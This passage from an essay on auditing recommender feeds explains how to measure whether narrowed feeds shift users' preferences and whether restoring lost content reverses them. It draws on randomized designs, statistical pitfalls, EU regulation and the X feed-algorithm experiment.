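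In an invented example, the news reader's interest in foreign news is 0.5, the app's estimate of it is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.1. An ordinary week gives an ω of 0.1, which moves the estimate by only 0.04, so the feed stays the same. A week of extra foreign stories gives an ω of 0.5, which moves the estimate by 0.2, so the app starts serving more foreign news and continues after the extra stories stop. Her clicks on foreign news rise and stay higher because the app has changed. An auditor could mistake those clicks for a revived preference, although her preference has been 0.5 all along.

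### Whether the users or the feed had changed

The main evidence for this explanation is how the effects spread. Luo and colleagues argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty should fade quickly and stay close to the celebrity videos, whereas the campaign's effects lasted for weeks and reached many of the platform's 38 content categories. But the effect on late-night use halved within a week of the campaign and had shrunk by about three quarters by the eighth week, so the users themselves may also have changed temporarily.

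A more serious alternative explanation is that the reminders acted as advertising, making people want more celebrity content, and the recommender responded to that demand. To test this, the researchers measured how often each category had appeared alongside celebrity content in fans' feeds before the campaign. Categories with closer links gained more in recommendations. If the videos had advertised celebrity content, conversion rates in these categories should also have risen more than in others, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

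However, conversion rates rose in almost every category, so users had become more likely to watch whatever they were shown. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category, but concede that they cannot fully rule out a general increase in willingness to watch. The lack of any effect on live streams counts against a stronger attachment to the platform as a whole, but someone can develop a habit of scrolling through short videos without taking up live streams.

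They reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed. But habit could have caused some of the reshaping indirectly. The ranking depends on the time of day, so if night feeds contain more games and less news, people who stay up later will see more games and less news even if the recommender has learned nothing new about them.

The model also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates roughly match this prediction. The celebrity share of recommendations rose by 1.13% and 1.71% in the two groups just below the most exposed fifth of users, and hardly changed in that top fifth. But none of the differences from the top fifth was statistically significant, so this pattern adds little support for the model.

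The recommender's learning is still a plausible explanation, best supported by the changes in recommendations. But the researchers inferred updates to users' profiles from the feed, without observing the profiles themselves, and they measured only engagement. A follow-up could have given both groups the same unpersonalized feed for a few weeks. If the treatment group had still watched more at night, the cause would probably have been a change in the users themselves, through habit or preference. If the difference had vanished, the personalized feed would have been the likelier cause.

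Spillovers between users can also complicate audits. Recommenders pool data across users, so restoring foreign stories to some readers could change the comparison group's feeds too. Luo and colleagues expect that such spillovers made their estimates too small but were limited, partly because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group.

### Why one showing may not be enough

Even a reader who notices a restored story may learn little from it about her own tastes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model someone who discovers her preferences by trying things. Each experience gives her a level of enjoyment

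u = α + x₁β₁ + … + xₙβₙ + ε,

where α is a known baseline, each x records how much of some ingredient the experience contained, each β is the true value of that ingredient to her, and ε is random noise with variance σ². She observes only the total, u, and has to work out the values from her whole history.

Noise alone can make a single trial misleading. Suppose the news reader would on average enjoy a foreign story one point more than a domestic one, but her mood and the quality of the writing add noise with a standard deviation of two points. One foreign story then has a 31% chance of pleasing her less than the domestic average. The average of 16 foreign stories has about a 2% chance of falling below the domestic average.

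A different problem arises when two features nearly always appear together. Suppose the app's foreign stories are nearly always long, and the reader finds them tiring. She can't tell whether she dislikes foreign news or long articles. Say she has read nine long foreign stories, one foreign story of ordinary length and one long domestic story, and already knows how much she enjoys a domestic story of ordinary length. The variances of her two estimates, for foreign content and for length, add up to 1.05σ². A tenth long foreign story barely changes that total, but a short foreign story cuts it to 0.39σ² because it separates foreign content from length.

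This example illustrates the paper's more general result that repeating the most common combination slows learning the most, while trying the least explored one speeds it up the most in a single step. Over a longer period, the best plan is to try each ingredient separately and equally often. With n ingredients and t trials of equal size, this gives a total variance of σ²n²/t. For four kinds of story and 40 trials, for instance, the total is 0.4σ².

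An auditor should restore foreign news on its own, not only as part of a mixed digest. If the reader overrates domestic gossip and underrates foreign reporting by the same amount, a digest with equal parts of each will tend to please her as much as she expected, so she will have no reason to revise either opinion.

A better sampling plan would give her about as many foreign stories as domestic ones, separately from other news, over several weeks. The stories should vary in length, region and tone. The plan should run longer for a kind of coverage she has never seen, since she has no earlier experience to draw on.

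The model is purely theoretical, and it assumes that people draw statistically sound conclusions from their experiences and that their true preferences never change. The second assumption is awkward in an audit, whose purpose is to find out whether preferences changed. The plan also cannot rule out readaptation, in which several weeks of foreign stories give the reader a new taste for them. The comparison group with extra science stories would help with this problem too.

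### Who can put options back

Users can do some of this themselves by switching feeds or clearing an assistant's memory. In the EU, Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to let users switch between the available versions directly and easily.

The Dutch case shows how slowly such rights can take effect. Meta changed its apps in January 2026, three months after the first ruling, but about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On March 10, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and raised the cap on penalties from €5 million to €10 million. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. By August, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Meta appeared to be following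 all the orders, though it had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders cover only Dutch users. Fabbri points out that the European Commission has not officially interpreted what Article 27 requires of a platform's design, and asks whether people will use the controls once they have them.

The right also does not guarantee restoration, because a feed without profiling might not contain the option a person lost, and Article 38 does not require a platform to clear a profile.

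Outside researchers can pay people to switch feeds, which lets them assign participants at random without the platform's help. Checking what each participant then sees takes work. When Bits of Freedom tested Meta's compliance, Meta was introducing the changes in stages and often showing different groups different versions of the same screen. The testers could not always tell whether an odd result came from an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply.

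Article 40 of the DSA lets officially vetted researchers obtain internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, such as threats to civic discourse or fundamental rights. With suitable records, they could compare the items a platform could have shown users with those it did show. Article 40 does not let them change anyone's feed, however, so it helps an auditor find foreclosed options but not restore them.

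Platforms can both identify foreclosed options and restore them. They hold the candidate sets and profiles, and they can adjust rankings, change defaults and run randomized experiments. They also decide what outsiders learn. For example, the platform in the sleep experiment never told Luo and colleagues how large the ranking bonus was. A company that earns money from engagement has reason to prefer audits that treat increased viewing as a success.

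Regulators can demand changes, but current law directs them more to risks than to preferences. On November 6, 2026, the European Commission objected that TikTok's feed recommends more and more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce such risks, not on the right to an unprofiled feed. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the German advocacy group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counted this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and observed that the company had so far faced no far-reaching consequences. An option-restoration audit could test a remedy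 in such a case by checking whether users' interest in other subjects recovers when the feed becomes more varied.

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, but the ban probably would not cover the news reader's feed. Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, examined the June 2023 draft, which prohibited subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, impair their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They objected that a system could escape the ban by changing someone's preferences now and her behaviour much later, and they proposed adding preferences to the text. The adopted Article 5 still refers to behaviour and does not mention preferences. A ranking that gradually stops serving foreign news might involve no deliberate manipulation, and it would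 be hard to show significant harm.

### Consent

Restoring an option is also an attempt to influence someone, and it can do harm even when well intended, as the sleep campaign showed. An auditor needs the participants' consent, and separate consent for any reset that would delete their data. Before restoring an option, the auditor should save a copy of each profile and its settings so that participants who leave can have their previous feeds back.

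Full disclosure could spoil the test by making the hidden stories seem forbidden and therefore more appealing. One compromise is to tell the reader at the start that her feed may change in one of several ways over the coming months, then explain at the end what changed and why. She would agree to the range of possible changes without knowing which one she would get.

That compromise is easier to defend for foreign reporting than for content that could hurt her. If someone used to watch videos about extreme dieting and her feed no longer includes them, she has lost an option in the technical sense, but an auditor should not bring the videos back to see whether she still wants them.

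## Measuring the shift and the reversion

Even with consent, the auditor needs a way to estimate what the news reader's preferences would have been after a year with the foreign stories still available. Random assignment provides a comparison group, because at the start the readers who keep their foreign stories differ only by chance from those who lose them.

### Three randomized arms

The auditor divides readers at random into three groups, or arms. The unexposed arm keeps its foreign reporting throughout. The exposed arm gets a narrowed feed, without foreign reporting, until the study ends. The restored arm gets the same narrowed feed for the same period and then gets the foreign stories back. The auditor can wait until just before restoration to choose at random who gets the stories back, so that nobody behaves differently in anticipation.

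In the invented results below, each reader chooses between a foreign and a domestic story a hundred times. Her score is the number of times she picks the domestic story.

| Arm | At the start | Just before restoration | After restoration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unexposed | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Exposed throughout | 50 | 62 | 63 |
| Restored | 50 | 62 | 56 |

Just before restoration, the exposed readers score 12 points higher than the unexposed readers, and this gap is the induced shift. After restoration, the restored readers still score 4 points higher than the unexposed readers, so 4 points of the shift remain. They score 7 points lower than the readers whose foreign stories stayed hidden, so restoration lowered the score by 7 points relative to continued exposure.

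The reversion ratio uses the first two of these gaps:

R = 1 − D₂/D₁

D₁ is the exposed-minus-unexposed gap before restoration, and D₂ is the restored-minus-unexposed gap afterwards. Here R = 1 − 4/12, or 2/3. A ratio of 0 means the whole shift remains, and 1 means none does. The ratio rises above 1 if readers overshoot the unexposed arm, and falls below 0 if the shift keeps growing after restoration.

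A before-and-after comparison would give a different answer. The restored readers rose from 50 to 62 and fell back to 56, which looks like a reversion of 6 points out of 12, or 1/2. But the unexposed readers drifted from 50 to 52, perhaps because of an election at home, so a complete reversion would have brought the restored readers down to 52. If the unexposed readers had instead drifted down to 46, the same fall to 56 would have left a gap of 10 points between the groups and a ratio of only 1/6.

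The exposed-throughout arm shows how much of the reversion came from restoring the options. The gap shrank by 8 points in the restored arm, from 12 to 4, and by 1 point in the exposed-throughout arm, from 12 to 11. Without the second figure, the auditor would attribute all 8 points to restoration. The ratio is also a group average, so 2/3 could mean that every reader reverted two-thirds of the way, or that two-thirds of them reverted fully and the rest didn't change.

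Economists have run a trial with this structure, though not on AI. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied 234,000 US households in a programme that mailed people reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. A control group never received reports, some households received them throughout, and others stopped receiving them after about two years. At one site, households in the last group used 0.852 kilowatt-hours a day less than the control group before their reports stopped, and an average of 0.591 less over roughly the next two years. The reversion ratio was therefore about 0.31 at this site, compared with about 0.08 and 0.25 at the other two.

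Households at the first site that kept receiving reports went on to save more, about 0.93 kilowatt-hours a day. Compared with continuing the reports, stopping them therefore reduced savings by 0.339 kilowatt-hours a day, more than the 0.261 by which the dropped group's savings shrank. An auditor who reported only R would miss the growth in savings that stopping the reports had prevented.

### When an arm is missing

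Many platforms have already narrowed everyone's feed, so an auditor may have no unexposed arm. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they cannot justify keeping patients on a placebo for long. *Estimands for Randomized Discontinuation Designs in Oncology* (2025) describes a design in which researchers give every participant the drug, then randomly assign those who respond to continue it or switch to a placebo. An audit built this way could still estimate the −7, but not the 12 or the 4, so it could not produce a reversion ratio. Its results would also apply only to the kind of people selected for the second stage.

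Results from different withdrawal trials are also hard to compare. *Re-randomization-probability weighting for population-adjusted comparisons of maintenance outcomes across trial designs* (2026) lists features that affect what a withdrawal group experiences, including how long a drug persists, whether symptoms rebound, whether doctors taper the dose and when they assess patients. Audits of two apps could likewise produce different ratios because one app brought foreign stories back gradually or let readers return to the narrowed feed whenever they liked.

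### From clicks to preferences

Clicks in the feed are cheaper to collect than choices from test pairs, but they mix the reader's preference with the menu. A standard way to separate the two is the logit choice model, which gives the probability that someone picks item i from a menu M:

P(i from M) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ), summing over every item j in M

Here uᵢ measures how much a reader likes item i. Suppose one reader likes foreign and domestic stories equally, and her feed shows one foreign story beside three domestic ones. The model predicts she will click the foreign story 25% of the time. A second reader's feed shows one story of each kind, but her u is 1.1 higher for the domestic story, which makes her three times as likely to choose it. The model therefore predicts the same 25% for her, although her preferences differ from the first reader's. If both readers were shown one story of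 each kind, the first would choose the foreign story half the time and the second a quarter of the time.

When everyone chooses from the same two items, the log odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in liking, u₁ − u₂, so differences between menus no longer affect the measurement. The test pairs should be the same in every arm and look like ordinary stories, and their positions on the screen should be randomized. Park notes that clicks depend on an item's rank and the choices around it, and that a click in the news app's logs records only that someone opened an article, not how long they spent reading it.

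A well-known weakness of the logit model is its assumption that a new item takes choices from all the others in proportion to their popularity. But a second report on the same foreign election will mostly take clicks from the first. An auditor who still wants to use feed data can check the model by changing menus at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment in which Netflix did this. The company assigned users to eight arms of about a million each and, for five weeks, showed each arm more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows, in place of others. The researchers could then test whether their model had correctly estimated the effect of recommendations on viewing.

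*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, describes Google's use of a "post-period", a follow-up in which both groups get the same treatment after the experiment ends. The sleep campaign had no such follow-up. The restored and unexposed arms of an audit are in a post-period once they have the same feed, provided that the recommender's old profiles are not still changing what each arm sees.

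To track changes while the treatment was still running, the same researchers also showed the new version of the ads each day to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one, and compared them with people who had seen the new version for months. An auditor could copy this by giving the narrowed feed to some unexposed readers for a single day. If long-exposed readers clicked differently from these readers on that day's feed, the difference would be due to their earlier exposure.

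Even on a common menu, the ratio depends on the scale. In the main example, converting the scores to log-odds barely changes R, which stays at about 0.67. The choice matters more near the ends of the scale. If the unexposed arm scores 90, the exposed arm 98 and the restored arm 95, the ratio is 0.38 in points and 0.56 in log-odds. The auditor should choose a scale before seeing the data.

### Ratings, payments and stated attitudes

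Ratings avoid the menu problem because the reader judges one story at a time. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) uses a common formula in which a rating is the match between a list of numbers describing the user's preferences and a list describing the item, plus random noise. If a reader's weights are 0.2 for foreign content and 0.9 for politics, a story with a foreign value of 1 and a politics value of 0.5 gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.65, before noise. But people may change how they use the scale, so three stars might mean something different to the reader after a year of domestic gossip.

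The auditor could ask the reader to choose between a week of foreign reporting and various small sums of money, then carry out one of her choices at random so that she has a reason to answer honestly. The sum at which she switches measures how much she values the foreign stories, but it also depends on her income and on what else is available. She may love foreign news and still choose the money because she can hear the news free on the radio.

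Asking people what they like is the easiest method, and it captures broad interests better than particular choices. For 77% of 698 users in Park's study, the category they clicked most was one of their stated interests. When Park shuffled the lists of interests between users, the figure was still 62%, so much of the agreement came from categories that were popular with everyone. A reader may also have listed "world news" as an interest years ago and not reconsidered it since.

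All of these measures can fail if the reader does not pay attention to what she sees. To check this, the auditor could record how long a restored story stays on the screen, or mix its headline with some that never appeared and ask which ones she recognizes.

Survey questions can change people's answers. A survey about foreign news halfway through the year may remind a participant that it exists, which is a small restoration. To measure this effect, the auditor can survey a random half of each arm before restoration and everyone afterwards. If the two halves give different answers afterwards, the earlier survey had an effect.

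### False reversion

Some apparent reversion occurs without any change in preference. The purest case is regression to the mean. Suppose the auditor tests many exposed readers and restores foreign stories only to those who seem most attached to domestic news. High scorers include people with a strong preference and people who happened to score high that day, and the luck will not repeat. The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between people:

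expected second score = average + reliability × (first score − average)

If a test has a reliability of 0.7, a reader selected for scoring 10 points above average should score only 7 above average the next time, even if nothing about her has changed. An auditor who treated the 10 points as the shift would record a reversion ratio of 0.3. The auditor can avoid this error by selecting readers on one test, taking a fresh measurement as the baseline, and only then assigning them at random to restoration or continued exposure, so that any remaining regression toward the average affects both arms equally.

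*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty effects, which wear off, from primacy effects, in which engagement grows as people get used to a new feature. An early measurement would overstate lasting reversion if there is a novelty effect and understate it if there is a primacy effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a large novelty effect at Pinterest, where adding notification badges to the app raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. One platform at the industry workshop behind that paper discards the first few days of data because of novelty effects, although participants disagreed about how often these effects would change a decision.

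Dropout distorts the ratio when the people who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose the restored arm's average of 56 comes from a hundred readers, half back at 50 and half still at 62. If 25 of those at 62 find the foreign stories annoying and quit the study, the average of the remaining 75 falls to 54. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.83 even though no one's preference has changed.

Dropout is a realistic worry because restoration changes the product people are used to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a trial on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, in which 22.7% of participants who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could stay on the feed they had. They checked their results with Lee bounds. This method removes the highest scorers from the arm that kept more people until the two completion rates match, then repeats the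 calculation with the lowest scorers removed instead. The two estimates bracket the effect, assuming the treatment does not lead some people to stay and others to leave. Gauthier and colleagues concluded that dropout had not meaningfully affected their findings.

Some participants stay in the study but ignore their assignment. The auditor should still count them in their randomly assigned arm, because removing them would undo the randomization. Allcott and Rogers did this with the roughly 2% of households that opted out of the energy reports. Keeping these participants dilutes the estimate. If a fifth of the restored readers immediately go back to the narrowed feed, a true effect of −7 among the rest becomes an average of −5.6. Dividing −5.6 by 0.8 recovers the −7. The sleep campaign's estimates for users who got a reminder rely on the same method and assumption.

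Demand effects arise when participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly. A reader who sees foreign stories reappear, and then gets a questionnaire about foreign news, can easily guess the purpose of the study. The auditor can mix the relevant pairs with others about sport or science, and can give the reader's choices real consequences by sending her the articles she picks. It also helps if the people who run the tests do not know which arm of the study she is in.

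### How long to wait

The right waiting time depends on how preferences move once the stories are back, and theorists have built models that disagree about this.

In one family of models, opinions always return to a starting value. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent an opinion as a number x between −1 and 1, with an innate value x₀. When a user consumes a recommendation u, her next opinion is

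αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

When she ignores it, the recommendation drops out and the other two weights scale up to fill the space:

(α/(α+β))x₀ + (β/(α+β))x

If a user with an innate opinion of −1 keeps consuming recommendations at +1, and α and β are both 0.2, her opinion settles at 0.5. If she then stops, each step halves her distance from −1, so her opinion moves to −0.25, −0.63 and −0.81, and the reversion ratios are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88. She will revert completely given enough time, but only because the model includes an assumed pull toward the innate opinion. The model also doesn't specify whether a step lasts a day or a season, which an auditor would most like to know.

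A user's contacts can keep her opinion from fully reverting. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) replaces the user's own previous opinion with the average opinion of her contacts, who may still be consuming recommendations. If that average stays at 0.5, the same user returns only to −0.25 and remains there, half as far from her innate opinion as before.

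A three-arm audit could miss this. Unexposed users with the same innate opinion and similar contacts would also be at −0.25, so the gap between the restored and unexposed arms would be zero and the reversion ratio would be 1. To detect the influence of contacts, the auditor would have to assign whole groups of friends to the same arm. Allcott and Rogers describe a similar precaution at one of their sites, where the programme randomized 952 blocks of neighbouring households in case people discussed their reports. There was no sign of such spillovers.

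Von Weizsäcker's cases in which a person can get stuck belong to a second family of models, with several resting points. To see how a temporary push can cause this, suppose a preference x changes at the rate x − x³ + h, where h is the push from the feed. Without a push, the preference can rest at −1 or +1. A reader who starts at −1 and receives a push of 0.3 moves to about −0.79, then returns to −1 when the push ends. A push of 0.5 removes the lower resting point, so she moves to about 1.19 and settles at +1 when the push ends. Her reversion ratio then stops at about 0.09 however long the auditor waits, whereas it would have approached 1 after the push of 0.3.

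Researchers have found related behaviour in models of recommenders. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), a user and a recommender typically settle into a pattern where recommendations are mostly on one side or mostly on the other. *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) analyses a network in which two additional points of consensus appear once recommendations exceed a threshold strength. In *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (2015), Zeng, Yeung and colleagues found hysteresis, meaning that the state of the system depends on its history as well as on present conditions, but their model concerns the popularity of items rather than individuals' tastes. These results are all theoretical, and none establishes that a news reader's interests have more than one resting point.

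An auditor can look for the difference by measuring repeatedly. In the invented figures below, the gap between the restored and unexposed arms starts at 12 points. In one case it shrinks by a third each month and eventually disappears. In the other, it falls toward 4 points, closing half the remaining distance each month.

| Months after restoration | Gap with slow, complete reversion | Gap with a floor of 4 points |
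|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The two cases are identical after one month and would be hard to tell apart in noisy data after two. By the sixth month, the gap has almost closed in the first case and has stopped changing in the second.

Six months is long by industry standards. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months. Participants at their workshop said that changes to a feed's ranking can take about a month to produce half their long-run effect on daily users. Changes in the amount of advertising take longer to show their full effect. At the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. Effects occasionally even change direction. When Facebook began to send only its more relevant notifications, people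 initially spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

Those figures describe how effects build up, and an effect may fade at a different speed. The energy trial measured fading directly. Savings decayed by 10% to 20% a year after two years of reports, but four to eight times faster between the first few reports. Allcott and Rogers suggest that repetition had given people time to form habits or replace appliances. By analogy, a pilot audit that hides foreign stories for two weeks could find quick reversion even if people would revert more slowly after a year without those stories.

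The auditor should therefore set several measurement dates in advance, with the last one late enough to show whether the gap has levelled off. An auditor who chose the end date after seeing the scores could stop at whichever ratio looked best.

### How many participants

Preference shifts from feeds can be small, so audits need large arms. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power with the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each of two equal arms is

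n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 15.7/d²

where d is the difference between the arms in standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm shifted an index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 1,090 people per arm. But an auditor who wants to know whether half the shift has reverted must detect a difference of 0.06 between the restored and exposed-throughout arms, and that takes about 4,360 per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

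A good baseline measurement reduces these numbers. If starting scores correlate at 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for the starting scores cuts the required numbers by about half, to roughly 560 and 2,220. An auditor who expects a fifth of participants to drop out has to recruit 25% more.

The reversion ratio, R, is less stable than the gaps it compares. With 1,090 people per arm and no baseline adjustment, an estimated shift of 0.12 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.20. If the remaining gap is exactly 0.04, R could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8, depending on the true size of the original shift. The auditor should report both gaps and their uncertainty alongside R, and should not calculate R when the original shift is hard to distinguish from zero.

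### When nothing seems to revert

A statistically non-significant difference between the restored and exposed-throughout arms does not alone show that the preference failed to revert. The effect may be absent or negligible, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect it. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call inferring no effect from a non-significant result one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

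Suppose the original shift was 0.12 standard deviations, and the restored arm ends up 0.02 below the exposed-throughout arm. With 1,090 people in each arm, the 90% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to +0.05. The difference is not significant, but the result is compatible both with restoration having removed three quarters of the shift and with restoration having made it larger.

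An equivalence test can support the stronger claim. The auditor first decides which differences would be too small to matter. This takes judgement, and both Tomek and colleagues and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommend basing the decision on the smallest effect that would be of interest. Here the auditor might decide that restoration matters only if it moves the score by at least half of the original shift, which sets the bounds at −0.06 and +0.06. The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference is −0.06 or lower and the other of whether it is +0.06 or higher. If both possibilities are rejected at the 5% level, the auditor can conclude that any effect of restoration lies within the bounds. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them.

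The interval from −0.09 to +0.05 fails this check. With about 4,760 people per arm, the same estimate of −0.02 would have an interval from −0.05 to +0.01, which passes. That sample size gives the test 80% power if restoration has no effect. Narrowing the bounds to a quarter of the original shift, or 0.03, would require about 19,000 people per arm for the same power.

Claims of complete reversion need the same treatment. Even if the restored and unexposed arms do not differ significantly, part of the shift may remain. Only an interval that fits inside bounds chosen in advance can rule out a remainder large enough to matter. A large study can also find a statistically significant effect of restoration that lies within the bounds. That effect would be real but too small to count as reversion by the auditor's own standard.

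## What happened when feed algorithms were switched on and off

The trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues is probably the closest thing to an option-restoration audit on a real feed. The researchers moved some users onto the platform's algorithm and others off it, and only those moved onto it changed their political views. This suggests that a feed algorithm can change people's views in ways that turning it off doesn't reverse. But no participant was moved onto the algorithm and then off it, so the result has other possible explanations.

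### The experiment on X

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed, "Following", showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, "For you", was the default. It reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. The survey company YouGov recruited people in the US who used X at least several times a month and asked which feed they had been using. Of the 4,965 who finished the study, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

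The study then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one they had used before. Participants stayed on it for about seven weeks between July and September, and earned $2.50 for doing so and returning for a final survey. In that survey, 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension that some participants installed showed 89% of them on the assigned feed.

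The table gives the effects in standard deviations. In the first four rows, a positive number is a move in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---:|---:|
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.124 (P = 0.004) | +0.017 (P = 0.453) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 (P = 0.016) | +0.035 (P = 0.150) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 (P = 0.026) | 0.000 (P = 0.992) |
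| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.123 (P = 0.007) | +0.007 (P = 0.773) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 (P = 0.824) | +0.002 (P = 0.883) |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 (P = 0.014) | −0.055 (P = 0.081) |

The first column compares people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm with people who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The second column compares people who left the algorithm with people who stayed on it, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The effects of turning the algorithm on seem to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, since Democrats' views hardly changed.

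Neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest these attitudes may be too rigid to change in a few weeks.

### What the chronological feed brought back

On X, posts from news organizations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one, where political activists and entertainers had larger shares. Switching the algorithm off therefore restored roughly what the news reader in the running example had lost. Among the 599 participants who recorded their feeds at the end, those who had switched to the chronological feed saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets than those who had stayed on the algorithmic one.

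However, it did not significantly change how much conservative content they saw. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Participants who moved onto the algorithm began following more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations. If these participants had opened the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had never left that feed. There was no such difference before the experiment.

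X's setting does not reset the list of accounts a user follows, so a user who tries the algorithm for seven weeks and then switches it off returns to a different chronological feed from the one she left. Participants who switched the algorithm off still followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on, so their earlier feed was only partly restored.

An auditor could save each participant's follow list at the start and, with the participant's consent, restore it at the end. Asking people to prune their own lists might achieve little. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes a field experiment in which nudging people who followed sources of misinformation did not change whom they followed.

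The evidence about follow lists comes from only 2,387 participants who shared their account names, of whom 556 had started on the chronological feed. The lists were also not randomly assigned. Both the lists and the attitudes changed when the algorithm was switched on, but this does not establish that the lists would have kept the attitudes in place after it was switched off. People might have kept their new views anyway, because they had learned something or had stopped thinking about the issue.

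The study also provides little evidence on whether anyone's interest in news recovered, because its survey measured political attitudes rather than choices between kinds of content. The best available indication is that neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected how many news outlets people followed.

### Whether the shift outlasted the algorithm

The Nature Asia press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment did not test this, because participants who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were still assigned to it when they took the final survey.

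Unlike a three-arm audit, the X experiment drew its groups from two populations. Users who started on the chronological feed formed an unexposed group and an exposed group, while users who started on the algorithmic feed formed another exposed group and a restored group. Inferring persistence requires assuming that the algorithm had earlier moved the second population about as much as it moved the first during the study.

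That may be false. Someone who seeks out the chronological feed may dislike being steered and react strongly when a researcher pays her to use the algorithm. Someone who accepts the default may have scrolled past the same activists for years without changing her mind, so switching off her algorithm would have no effect.

The two groups differed measurably. Users who started on the chronological feed were on average a year and a half older than those who started on the algorithmic feed. They were also more often white (82% against 77%), more likely to have a college education (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the asymmetry remained.

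The researchers also used participants' backgrounds to predict which feed each person had started on. The effect of switching varied with the feed people had actually used, but not significantly with the predicted feed, so demographics are unlikely to explain the difference. But the same pattern would appear if some unmeasured trait led people to choose the chronological feed and also made them easier to influence. The researchers acknowledge this and name autonomy and desire for control as possible traits.

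Outside experts who praised the study also left open how long the effect lasts. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra called persistence a hypothesis, and the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

A follow-up could settle much of this by enrolling only people who already use the chronological feed. Everyone in the exposed groups would use the algorithm for seven weeks. The researchers would then randomly assign them to stay on it, return to the chronological feed with their new follow lists, or return with their old lists. If attitudes reverted only among people with their old lists, the new lists were sustaining the changed views. Such a trial would need far more than the 1,206 chronological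 users in this one.

### How much reversion the result can exclude

Calculated from the reported figures, the 95% interval for the effect on the attitude index of switching the algorithm off is about −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations. Reversion would be a negative effect, because it would undo a conservative shift. The data are therefore evidence against a fall of more than about 0.03.

If the algorithm originally moved these users by 0.124, as it did the other group, the best estimate of the reversion ratio is −0.14, a slight further move in the conservative direction. The interval is consistent with at most about a fifth of the shift having disappeared, or about a quarter after allowing for the uncertainty in 0.124. The result would also pass an equivalence test with the earlier example's bounds of ±0.06, because its 90% interval runs from −0.02 to +0.05.

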